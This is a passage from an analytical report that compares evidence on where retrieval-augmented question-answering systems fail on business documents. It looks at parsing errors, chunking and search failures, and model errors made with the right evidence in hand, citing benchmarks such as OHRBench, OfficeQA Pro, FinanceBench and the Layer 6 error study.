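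These results show that small structural failures can lead to wrong answers, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary work. Chen and colleagues chose the marks to probe weak points. They also treated the parser's reading of the undamaged page as correct, so the experiment doesn't count the parser's mistakes on clean pages. Even without damage, more than a third of the answers failed the exact-match test. Some of those may have been right but worded differently, and the experiment wasn't designed to find what caused the rest.

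### How much perfect text would help

The natural way to measure the harm from parsing is to replace the parser's output with perfect text and change nothing else. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this with the benchmark OHRBench. It has 8,561 pages from textbooks, legal and financial documents, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administrative files, and 8,498 questions about them. People corrected a commercial parser's output to produce the perfect text. GPT-4o wrote the questions from that text, and about 45 percent of its draft questions failed later checks.

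The pipeline, a standard one, cut the text into chunks of 1,024 tokens, retrieved two for each question, and passed them to a small language model. The score is F1, which here measures how closely an answer matches the gold answer. The system scored 36.1 with perfect text and 31.1 with the best parser, which is 14 percent lower.

People cite this result as evidence that parsing holds these systems back, and it does show a real loss. But even with perfect text, the score was 63.9 points short of 100. With the best parser it was 68.9 points short, so perfect text would have recovered five of the missing points, or about 7 percent.

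When the researchers skipped the search and gave the models the right page in perfect text, the F1 score rose only to 43.9, less than half of the maximum. F1 can penalize a correct answer for its wording, so the true failure rate was probably lower than 56%, but errors in reading the page can't have caused any of these failures.

The answering models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, both small models from 2024, so the totals are only of historical interest. A supporter of the parsing view could reasonably argue that these models were too weak to benefit from good text, and the same paper has some evidence for this. With Qwen2-7B, text from the best parser tested, a commercial one from Microsoft's Azure service, scored 2.4 points below perfect text. With Ext2Gen-8B-R2, a model designed to cope better with noisy retrieved text, every score was higher, but the gap grew to 4.0 points. If models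 keep improving faster than parsers, reading errors should make up a growing share of the remaining errors, though two small models are weak evidence of a trend.

The loss also varied with the type of document. With the best parser, search results were 5 percent worse than with perfect text for legal documents and 20 percent worse for financial documents, which have many more complex tables. An average across textbooks and newspapers may therefore understate the problem for an accounts department and overstate it for a law firm.

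#### Wrong characters and awkward formatting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise in parsed text. Semantic noise changes the meaning, as when a digit or a row label is wrong. Formatting noise leaves the meaning unchanged but adds clutter, such as codes for bold type, stray line breaks or an unusual way of writing a table.

Semantic noise came from running three parsers on page images with added blur, creases, shadows and similar damage. Formatting noise came from editing the error-free text directly. Severe semantic noise cut the performance of most search tools and models by nearly half. Formatting noise had little effect on questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it reduced performance by at most 12.7 percent in search and 9.1 percent in answering, and it affected a larger model less.

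One poor result can't be blamed on the parser or the model alone. Azure's output was closer to the perfect text, character by character, than that of the other parsers compared with it. Yet when Llama-3.1-8B answered from it, the score dropped from 35.9 to 24.0, far more than with less accurate parsers. After looking through the output, the researchers suspected that Azure's own formatting tags were the cause. Qwen2-7B had no such trouble with the same text. The parser had read the page fairly well and Llama could handle other text, but the two didn't work well together. A company therefore can't choose a parser from its accuracy score without trying it with the model that will use the text.

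### What a better parser is worth to an agent

Databricks has tested the view on stronger models and a task closer to business work. *OfficeQA Pro* uses 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins spanning nearly a century and containing more than 26 million numbers. Issues from before 1996 are scans. The researchers removed any hidden text layer from the PDFs, so systems had to read the pages themselves.

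The test has 133 questions. One asks for the slope and intercept of a line fitted to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942, and another compares defense spending in two years after correcting for inflation. Answers must match exactly, so a single misread digit can make one wrong. The test excludes questions that both of the best agents of the time had answered correctly, so low scores partly reflect how the questions were selected.

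The agents worked either from the original PDFs or from text that Databricks' parser had prepared. They also had either the whole archive or just the pages needed for the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly.

| Model running the agent | Whole archive, PDFs | Whole archive, parsed text | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
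| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | 34.1 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 59.6 |

Better parsing helped every agent in both conditions. With the whole archive to search, it raised the average score by 12.5 points and made the agents four to nine times faster. The benefit varied widely between agents. GPT-5.4 got 27 more questions right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got eight more, a gain small enough that chance may account for part of it.

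The paper's headline figure is a 16.1 percent average relative gain from better parsing. That matches the average for agents that already had the right pages, but the same calculation gives about 44 percent for agents that had to search the archive. Well-parsed text makes the right table easier to find as well as easier to read, so the headline figure understates the parser's value in the more realistic setting, where agents have to search.

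However, giving the agents the right pages helped more than giving them better text. It raised the average score by 17.5 points even when they had to work from PDFs. GPT-5.4 was the exception and gained slightly more from the parser. With both the right pages and better text, the agents still got about 40 percent of the questions wrong.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues attribute a failure rate of 40 to 50 percent to parsing errors when agents use the original PDFs. Their parser prevented far fewer failures than that, reducing the number of wrong answers across the three agents from 263 to 213, or by about a fifth. Both findings can be true if the better parser still misreads many tables, as the researchers say it does, or if agents answer many questions incorrectly for another reason even when they have the right numbers.

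Their account of the remaining errors supports the second explanation. When agents had the right pages and good text, most of their mistakes came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, such as the one for sample variance instead of population variance. Agents also took values from the wrong row or column, much as in the earlier Bank of America example.

#### The choice of comparison

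Databricks was testing its own parser, so the comparison needs a close look. The agents with PDFs could have used their models' ability to look at pages, but the researchers report that none did. The agents relied instead on free OCR programs and similar tools that Databricks had installed for them. The table therefore shows the parser's advantage over those tools.

Databricks also compared its parser with two others, using its own agent and the same three models. Accuracy averaged 50.4 percent with its parser, 38.4 percent with the open-source parser Docling, and 31.1 percent with a product from unstructured.io. The 19-point gap between the best and worst results is the strongest evidence in the paper that the choice of parser matters. However, Databricks chose the competitors and their settings, and left out the parsers from the other large cloud companies. The question set, on the other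 hand, works against Databricks, because the agents used to remove the easier questions had worked from its parsed text. The set therefore excludes many questions that its parser had already helped to solve.

The researchers also gave 30 questions, drawn from a set that includes easier ones, to three people who had helped to write the benchmark. They had the right pages and could read them without difficulty, but answered only 51.1 percent correctly. When they were wrong, they usually picked a figure close to the one the question asked for, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. Agents with the same pages scored 71.1 percent from PDFs and 72.2 percent from parsed text, so better parsing added about one correct answer in 90 on this sample.

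All of these scores date from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The totals have probably gone up. It is harder to guess how the parser's share of the errors has changed, because newer models may be better at both reading pages and reasoning.

### Letting the model read the page itself

If turning a page into text loses information, a business could give the page image directly to a vision-language model instead. The model would then have the layout, which shows that a heading spans three columns or that "in thousands" applies to everything below it. This is the most direct reply to the parsing view because it would make a separate parser unnecessary.

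Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same answering model, Qwen2-VL-7B. VisRAG, a system that searches and reads page images, scored 40.2 overall. The best parsed text in that comparison scored 40.6 and perfect text 46.8. The near tie hides large differences between types of question:

| Where the answer is | Page images | Text from Qwen2.5-VL | Text from MinerU | Perfect text |
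|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 50.7 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| Tables | 40.3 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 41.7 |
| Charts | 30.6 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 39.8 |
| Paragraphs that must be joined | 15.6 | 13.3 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

Page images did better where meaning depends on layout, as in tables and charts. In charts, much of the information is in the height of a bar or the path of a line, which a text parser may leave out entirely. Parsed text did better on dense pages, and MinerU's text was far better when paragraph order mattered. None of the approaches matched perfect text on tables or charts, so reading page images directly also lost information.

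*OfficeQA Pro* makes a similar comparison with much stronger models. Each model received the right pages and could search the web, but had to answer in a single call rather than work as an agent. With page images, GPT-5.4 answered 57.1 percent of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 52.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 36.1 percent. When text from Databricks' parser replaced the images, the scores rose to 65.4, 56.4 and 57.1 percent.

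GPT-5.4 did about 15 percent worse on questions about documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on questions about later ones. The researchers attributed the gap to misread tables and wrong values from old scans. Reading the image directly had evidently not removed the errors that the parsing view describes, which now happened inside the answering model.

The size of the gap varied by model. It was 21 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but under four points, or five questions, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini also scored 13.5 points higher when given the page images in one call than when run as an agent with OCR tools on the same pages. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the free OCR tools may have been less accurate than Gemini's own vision.

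Models have improved since then. On PureDocBench, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both from July 2026, each scored above 75 on photographed pages, ahead of every dedicated parser. In that benchmark, a model must transcribe the whole page, which is harder than finding one figure on it, so a model that produces a mediocre transcription may still answer a single question about the page correctly.

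Poor images cause errors in even the best of these models. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.0 on clean pages and 75.3 on photographed ones, and GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell by about as much. The pages had the same wording and numbers, so the extra errors came from the image. Longer reasoning may not help with such errors, because a model can't always work out a digit it failed to read.

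The two approaches also overlap, since many parsers are now vision-language models. A separate parsing step adds a file that someone can compare with the page. When a model goes straight from image to answer, a misread digit and a misunderstood question can produce the same wrong number, and there is no intermediate output to examine. Asking the model to transcribe the page as well may not show which error occurred, because its reading can change with small differences in the image. In one PureDocBench example, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly read a hotel's revenue growth as +11% on the clean page and on the photographed one, but wrote 112% for the version with uneven lighting, where the figure was still clearly legible.

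## The view that errors begin when text is split and searched

A pipeline can give a wrong answer even when the parser transcribes every page correctly, because the model usually sees only the few chunks that search selects. Some researchers think the most important errors begin when the text is split and searched. *StrucChunk* (2026), a study of legal search, argues that how a system splits a structured legal document is the dominant factor in whether search finds the right passage. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, say that whether the correct text supports an answer depends mainly on retrieval quality. If they are right, a stronger model won't help much when search keeps returning the wrong page.

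### How splitting loses evidence

The simplest splitter cuts text after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a thought. Leung and colleagues give an example from their own system. A document said that the company Sunrise Holidays introduced an online booking platform in April 2019. The cut came just after that sentence, so the chunk that search returned began with the launch of "this user-friendly platform" and didn't say what the platform was. When asked what platform the company had introduced, the model replied that the text didn't specify it.

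Splitting a document can also make a passage hard to find. Another question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer was in a passage explaining that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60 percent of the world's typhoons form. Anyone reading the whole document would know which country this was, but the chunk didn't name it, so search ranked it too low.

Larger chunks keep more context together, but they also mix topics. One vector then represents several subjects, which makes the chunk a weaker match for a question about any one of them. Another common remedy is overlap, where each chunk repeats the end of the one before. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap brought no measurable benefit and made indexing more expensive. Up to about 5,000 tokens, splitting at the ends of sentences worked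 as well as a more expensive method that looks for changes of meaning. Answer quality fell once the model received more than about 2,500 tokens, though the model was small and current models can probably handle more.

### How search loses evidence

Embedding search can find a relevant passage even when its wording differs from the question's. But it turns the whole question into one vector, even if the question has two parts. Leung and colleagues asked about financing at Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and at Energex Corp. in 2021. All the top-ranked chunks were about one company, so the model lacked half the evidence it needed.

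Keyword search looks for the words in the question. BM25, the usual method, scores a chunk by how often those words appear in it and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. This works well for names and invoice numbers, but badly when an analyst types "capex" and the filing has only "capital expenditure".

Many systems run both searches and merge the two ranked lists. A standard formula adds up a chunk's score from each list:

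score = 1 / (60 + rank in list 1) + 1 / (60 + rank in list 2)

A chunk that ranks first in one list and 100th in the other scores 0.0226, while a chunk that ranks 20th in both scores 0.0250. The merged list therefore puts the mediocre match ahead of the one that embedding search may have correctly ranked first.

Reranking the shortlist can't recover a chunk that search missed, and it can drop a relevant one. One question in the Layer 6 test asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had the longer sentence. Search found the length of both sentences, but the reranker dropped the chunk with Price's eight years, and the model gave Torres's four years as the longer sentence. *StrucChunk* cites an earlier legal benchmark in which a general-purpose reranker cut recall from 61 to 48 percent. Adding a reranker to embedding search helped in the financial test by Kobeissi and Langlais, so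 a company needs to test one on its own documents.

### The right filing but the wrong page

Kobeissi and Langlais measured where search fails, using 150 questions from FinanceBench, a public test about company filings. They retrieved five chunks of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. The table shows how often they retrieved the right filing and what share of the pages containing the evidence they retrieved.

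| Search method | Right filing | Right pages |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 32% | 7% |
| Keyword and embedding search merged | 61% | 23% |
| Embedding search | 88% | 34% |
| Embedding search with drafted passages and a reranker | 93% | 46% |
| A page scorer trained on filings | 95% | 55% |
| Embedding search within the right filing only | 100% | 60% |

In the fourth method, a language model drafts four imaginary passages that might answer the question, and the system searches for text that resembles them. This helps because the drafts sound more like a filing than the question does. But the search still missed 40 percent of the pages, even when the researchers restricted it to the right filing. Long filings repeat the same templates, tables and phrases, so many pages look relevant.

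*AfriEconQA* (2026) found the same pattern in World Bank reports. The right report was among the top five results for 91 to 96 percent of questions, but the chunk containing the evidence was among them for only 42 to 50 percent. A tool may therefore find the right passage much less often than a vendor's figure for finding the right document suggests.

Contracts can be harder still. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched a pool of 362 documents for passages in non-disclosure agreements. More than 95 percent of the chunks they retrieved came from the wrong document. The agreements share most of their wording and differ mainly in names and dates, which a chunk from the middle of a contract may not include. For a query about an agreement with a company called Evelozcity, the top result was the title of another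 company's agreement.

Better search improves answers, within limits. On 50 numerical questions, Kobeissi and Langlais' answering model gave a matching number 12 percent of the time with the fourth method in the table and 34 percent of the time when they restricted the search to the right pages. Even then, about two-thirds of the answers were wrong. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and now old, so a current model would probably make fewer errors of its own.

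### The Layer 6 study

Leung and colleagues at Layer 6 AI in Toronto tried to count the errors that begin at each stage. Their pipeline cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens with an overlap of 25. Embedding search returned eight chunks, a reranker kept five, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answer. The model had at most 640 tokens of evidence. The main test was the English part of DragonBall, which has 3,108 questions in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The study excludes faults in the documents themselves, so it doesn't measure how many errors begin in parsing.

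GPT-4o compared each answer with the gold answer and marked 832 as wrong, or 27 percent. The researchers' classifier then assigned each wrong answer to a stage. It used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the chunks needed to answer the question, and then worked backward through the pipeline:

1. If more than half of the needed chunks had reached the answering model, it blamed generation. It did the same if there were no such chunks, since the question was then probably unanswerable.
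2. If not, and the reranker had dropped a needed chunk, it blamed reranking.
3. If not, and the needed chunks covered less than 80 percent of the question's key concepts, it blamed chunking.
4. It blamed retrieval for the rest.

GPT-4o-mini then chose among 16 error types. It did this ten times for each answer, and the most frequent choice counted.

| Stage | Error type | What happens | Wrong answers |
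|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense alone | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Chunks are so large that they mix topics | 32 |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates linked information | 207 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | Search misses relevant chunks | 229 |
| | Low relevance | Chunks are only loosely related to the question | 33 |
| | Semantic drift | Chunks match the keywords but not the intent | 0 |
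| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed chunk | 53 |
| | Low precision | The reranker promotes irrelevant chunks | 6 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should decline | 6 |
| | Fabricated content | The model adds unsupported content | 34 |
| | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its own background knowledge | 4 |
| | Incomplete answer | The answer lacks important details | 17 |
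| | Misinterpretation | The model misreads the chunks | 178 |
| | Contextual misalignment | A true answer doesn't address the question | 14 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or their order | 3 |
| | Numerical error | The model miscalculates or misstates a figure | 16 |

By these counts, chunking caused 28.7 percent of the errors, retrieval 31.5 percent, reranking 7.1 percent and generation 32.7 percent. (The paper prints 29.7 percent for chunking, but its own counts give 28.7.) About two-thirds of the errors therefore began before generation.

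Fabricated content accounts for only 4 percent of errors, and Leung and colleagues suggest that researchers may be paying too much attention to it compared with chunking and retrieval. But the classifier records the cause of each error, so when a model invents an answer because search missed the right chunk, the study counts the error under retrieval. Fabrication may therefore be common in what users read even if it is rarely the first cause of an error.

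#### The repair experiment

The researchers next tried to fix the most frequent faults. They split the text at sentence boundaries, keeping the chunks about the same size, and passed more chunks to the model. Accuracy rose from 73.3 to 82.8 percent.

| Stage blamed | Errors before | Share before | Errors after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 28.7% | 88 | 16.5% |
| Retrieval | 262 | 31.5% | 130 | 24.3% |
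| Reranking | 59 | 7.1% | 28 | 5.2% |
| Generation | 272 | 32.7% | 288 | 53.9% |
| Total | 832 | 100% | 534 | 100% |

After the repair, the number of generation errors hardly changed, while errors from the other stages fell from 560 to 246. Generation's share of the total therefore rose from a third to more than half, which does not mean the repair made the model worse. Even if generation errors had stayed at exactly 272, their share would have risen to 52.5 percent.

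The small increase, from 272 to 288, may have occurred because search found the right evidence for more questions, which gave the model more chances to misread it. Assuming that every correct answer had enough evidence behind it, the model's failure rate on questions with enough evidence was 10.7 percent before the repair and 10.1 percent afterward.

The experiment is good evidence that splitting and search were causing many of the errors, since changing them removed more than a third of all wrong answers. It is unclear which change helped more, because the researchers made both at once. They also measured the improvement on the same questions they had used to find the faults, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

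#### How far the result applies

Leung and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tuned the pipeline much. Critics can fairly argue that a system with such short chunks was bound to have trouble with splitting, and that a simple repair fixed much of it. The chunk size did come from the best configuration reported by DragonBall's creators, though. The weak answering model probably biases the result in the other direction, because a current model would likely misread fewer chunks, so splitting and search would account for a larger share of the errors.

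The share of errors from each stage also varies between document sets. On CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the classifier found no chunking errors and attributed 76 percent of the 1,222 wrong answers to generation. People had prepared its passages by hand so that each made sense alone, yet 25 percent of the answers were wrong, almost as many as on DragonBall. Someone who blames splitting could cite the lack of chunking errors as proof that good splitting works, but it didn't guarantee a reliable system. The same reranker caused 31 percent of the errors on the Chinese part of DragonBall and 7 percent on the English part.

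The classifier is the most serious weakness. The researchers labeled 377 wrong answers by hand, and the classifier's label matched theirs for only 57.8 percent of them. It attributed 122 errors to generation, compared with 93 in the hand labels. One likely reason is its rule that more than half of the needed chunks is enough. If a question needs three chunks and the model gets two, the classifier attributes the error to generation, even if the missing chunk contained the answer.

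Correcting this bias would strengthen the case against splitting and search. Human labelers traced 75 percent of the 377 errors to a stage before generation, while the classifier traced 68 percent. But the labelers were the researchers themselves, and they had to pick the earliest stage that showed a fault, which favors early stages when more than one fails.

### Putting the context back

One remedy for chunks that have lost their context is to add it back. Reuter and colleagues had a model summarize each contract in about 150 characters and put the summary at the start of every chunk. This roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document. In the Evelozcity example, the summary named the company, and search then found the right agreement and a relevant clause. More detailed summaries, designed with two legal experts, did no better overall. With them, search for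 the Evelozcity question found the right contract but returned its opening boilerplate.

The AI company Anthropic popularized a more expensive version, in which a model writes a separate note for every chunk. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes notes of 50 to 100 tokens and cites reported gains of 5 to 15 percent in retrieval precision. It also notes that search still returns disconnected fragments when the facts are spread over several documents. For example, a note that names Vanguard would not bring in the chunk about Energex.

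How much the notes help depends on the model that writes them. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of cross-references in legal texts, examined 22 questions that depended on context from elsewhere. Embedding search placed the target chunk in its top ten for 15 of them, and keyword search did so for 14. Four targets appeared in neither top ten, and the notes for all four added no new context, often because they paraphrased the chunk. *ConTra* (2026) argues that earlier tests undervalued such notes because they looked only at embedding search, although a reranker can also read the notes.

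### Giving the model the whole document

Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a company could give the model whole documents instead of splitting them. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 162 safety questions about three factory machines, using two small, cheap models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. The models answered 73.1 percent of the questions correctly with all three manuals in the input, compared with 65.4 percent when embedding search chose the text, but including all the manuals used 26 times as many tokens per question.

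Full access therefore cut the error rate of 34.6 percent by 7.7 points, or about a fifth. That is a smaller drop than we would expect if search caused most errors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because a long input can also cause errors, for example if the model overlooks something in the middle. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which retrieved passages, kept in their original order, gave better results than the full document.

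Whether full text or retrieval works better also depends on the model and the task. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarizes a benchmark of novels, papers and reports in which stronger models did better with the full text and weaker ones with retrieved passages. Full text was better for reasoning and comparison. Retrieval was more reliable when the model should have refused to answer, which matters to a business that prefers leaving a field blank to filling it with a guess.

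Most business archives are too large for this approach. The 84 filings in FinanceBench contain 9.8 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 accepts about 1.05 million. A single filing averages 117,000 tokens and would fit easily. A company could therefore use search only to find the right filing, which works fairly well, and give the model the whole filing instead of searching for the right page, which is much harder. The search could still return the wrong filing, and the company would pay for all the filing's tokens with every question.

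### Letting the model search again

An agent can check its first results for gaps and search again with different words. It can also search for each company separately, which addresses the two-company problem. For 18 of the 120 questions tested in *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the agent found the right document only after the first round of search. In other cases, more searching led it to plausible but wrong evidence.

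On company filings, agents that search for information now do nearly as well as models given the right pages. In *AgenticRAG*, a Microsoft study, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave a model tools to search a collection, look for words within a document and open it at a chosen line. With GPT-5-mini, the agent answered 92 percent of the FinanceBench questions correctly. The same model scored 94 percent when the researchers gave it the right pages, so imperfect search led to about three more wrong answers per 150 questions.

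The paper compares that 92 percent with a score of 24 percent for traditional RAG, but this comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit of repeated search. The lower score comes from *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study that used Claude 3 Sonnet, a much older model. When Subramanian and colleagues turned the same model into an agent with keyword search, its score rose by only six to eight points. On five other sets of documents, the agent did slightly worse on average than traditional RAG. Much of the jump to 92 percent must therefore come from better models or tools.

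Agents also use a lot of tokens. Suresh and colleagues' agent used about 115,000 tokens per FinanceBench question, 7.8 times as many as a single search and about as many as reading one average filing from start to finish. The researchers plan to send simple questions to ordinary RAG and keep the agent for complex ones. The agent's main weakness was questions with many relevant documents, because it tends to explore a few promising ones in depth.

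Repeated search may also reduce the need for embeddings. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, compared plain keyword matching with embedding search in agents. When the results went straight into the model's input, keyword matching did better with every combination of model and software. This is the opposite of the FinanceBench result for single searches, perhaps because an agent whose first keywords fail can try others. The study is weak evidence about filings or contracts, however, because it used 116 questions about long chat histories and one of the agent programs began every question with some embedding results.

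The software around the model mattered about as much as the search method. With keyword matching, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 percent in one agent program and 76.7 percent in another. GPT-5.4's score fell from 93.1 to 55.2 percent when the program saved the search results to a file for the model to open instead of showing them directly. In such a case, the search may have found evidence that the model didn't use.

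Search errors are more likely in harder collections. In the Databricks test on Treasury bulletins, agents did much better once they had the right pages. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test on 800 varied PDFs. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro and keyword search, answered 82.2 percent of the questions correctly. People using the same search tool also scored 82.2 percent, but people who had the right pages scored 99.4 percent. The paper concludes that retrieval remains the main bottleneck.

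That conclusion is better supported for people than for models, because no model took the test with the right pages. The test's makers also reserved 100 of the 500 places for questions that no current model could solve, so a ceiling near 80 percent is partly built into the test.

The paper also classifies 3,273 errors made by agents of varying strength. The agents had the wrong document in 35.7 percent of cases and the right document but the wrong page in 23.0 percent. They had the right page but gave a wrong answer in 28.8 percent, and they refused to answer in the rest. Search failures made up well over half of the total, but weak models contributed many of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the wrong document on only 4.0 percent of all questions, while it found the right page and still answered wrongly on 8.6 percent. For the strongest agents, the paper describes retrieval as largely solved and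 getting the answer from the page as the remaining bottleneck.

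## The view that the model errs with the right evidence before it

A model can have the correct page and still give a wrong answer. When Databricks gave agents the right Treasury pages in well-parsed text, the agents still got about 40 percent of the questions wrong. People who see this as the main problem argue that better parsing and search eventually stop reducing errors, and that a business then needs a model that reads more carefully or declines to answer when it should.

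Joren, Zhang and colleagues argued for this view early on in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They found that models answered a fair number of questions wrongly even when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them, and concluded that better retrieval alone could not fix retrieval-based systems.

### What counts as enough evidence

Before blaming the model for an error, we need to know that the text it received was good enough. Joren and colleagues, mostly at Google, call the text sufficient if a reader could give a plausible, definite answer from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille that weekend makes the text sufficient.

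The definition doesn't require a gold answer, so a company can apply it to live questions, but text can also count as sufficient when it is wrong. For example, an outdated price list gives a plausible, definite answer to a question about a price.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the text as sufficient or not, after checking that it agreed with human labels in 93 percent of 115 test cases. They then tested several models on three public sets of questions. The largest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the text was sufficient, but when they did not answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often failed even with sufficient text.

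In some of these failures, the source contradicted the gold answer, so a model that read the source faithfully was marked wrong. In others, the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues say they had difficulty identifying the cause in a substantial number of cases. The models are now at least two generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction is still useful.

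### Taking the answer from a similar document

A search that finds the right annual statement or contract draft often returns near-identical ones too. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test of this by Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr. Faircloth asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements under three conditions.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
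|---|---|---|
| Only the right statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row covers only the questions the models answered. In the second row, the models always had the right statement, so the drop can't have come from search missing it. Seekr used attribution, which estimates how much each source influenced an answer, and found that the models appeared to rely on a statement from another year.

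The drop amounts to eight answers for Llama and four for Qwen. Qwen's drop is small enough to be chance. Even if no question changed from wrong to right, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight if both directions were equally likely. Eight changes would do so one time in 128, so Llama's result is more convincing.

Seekr also sells attribution as part of its product, so it benefits from a finding that ordinary accuracy scores miss this kind of error. Both models date from 2024.

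*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 270 questions about 85 long documents, including financial reports, manuals and academic papers. Each model answered the questions once with only the right document and again with two or four others added. The added documents were either on the same topic or chosen at random from others of similar length. The table shows the results with four added documents.

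| Model | Right document alone | Four on the same topic added | Four random ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5-mini gave 15 fewer correct answers with added documents on the same topic and four fewer with random ones, so similarity seems to have done more harm than length. Grok 4.3 gave 17 fewer with similar documents and ten fewer with random ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave only two fewer with similar documents. The differences are small, and Luo and colleagues ran each test once, so they treat the pattern as suggestive.

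Their test was also easier than Seekr's. They excluded near-duplicates by requiring that shared words make up less than 45 percent of the two documents' combined vocabulary. Statements from the same agency for different years would probably fail that requirement, and these are the documents an accounts department has. The small losses in this test therefore don't show that current models can reliably tell one year's statement from the next.

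The first column, which matters more to the argument, shows that all three models got about a quarter of the questions wrong when given only the right document. Some of these errors came from parsing, since accuracy rose to 79–81 percent when the models saw page images instead of converted text. But most of the errors remained, and no search tool could have prevented them.

Strict grading can exaggerate such errors. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tests models on a passage containing the answer, mixed with varying shares of misleading passages, and finds that the harm isn't proportional to the share. It also reviews 200 responses to one set of questions and finds that automatic text matching had marked 36 of them wrong even though their meaning was right. Luo and colleagues used a model judge instead, which avoids that problem but can make other mistakes.

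Input length itself can also reduce accuracy. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a search database, so it has an interest in persuading companies to send models less text. *ChronoDossier* (2026) tested frontier models on files describing personas over time. The models were less accurate on longer files, even though the top three retrieved passages included the right period for all 174 questions about a particular period.

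### Joining facts about two parties

A model can also copy a fact correctly and attach it to the wrong company or person. Suppose one supplier's contract requires 30 days' notice and another's requires 90. If someone asks about the first supplier and the model answers "90 days", citing the second supplier's contract, the answer is wrong even though the figure and the source are real.

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied this error in medicine, where a system asked about one drug presented clinical evidence about another. Under the most adversarial conditions, the error rate ranged from 8 to 87 percent across 13 models. Training on medical text made the error more common, with rates up to 86.7 percent. In a deployed system, they found the error in 7.8 percent of 740 drug-disease pairs, and more often for recently approved drugs.

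When the drug-specific clinical evidence was removed from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug but made things up instead. Removing the misleading text changed the type of error but did not prevent errors, which supports the view that the fault lies partly in the model. However, a system with no evidence on the requested drug also has a search problem or a gap in its collection, and the model's mistake is failing to state that the evidence is missing.

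*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how systems combine true facts about different parties into a false statement about one of them. Such mix-ups have reached the courts, and Forrester reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. A company that publishes such answers to customers may therefore be unable to defend itself by showing that its sources were accurate.

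### Answering from memory

Models may answer from facts they learned in training instead of from the document. This is hard to notice when the remembered answer is right. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports on CiteVQA, a test that requires a model to mark the evidence for its answer in the document. A correct answer with the wrong location scores zero. Models often answered correctly but marked the wrong place, and ordinary tests of document reading would count those answers as correct.

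A model that marks the wrong location for its answer may have used its memory, or it may have read the right line and then marked another one. A test that checks only the answer doesn't show whether the model read it in the document or remembered it. Such a test could mislead a business that tries a tool on public filings and then uses it on private contracts.

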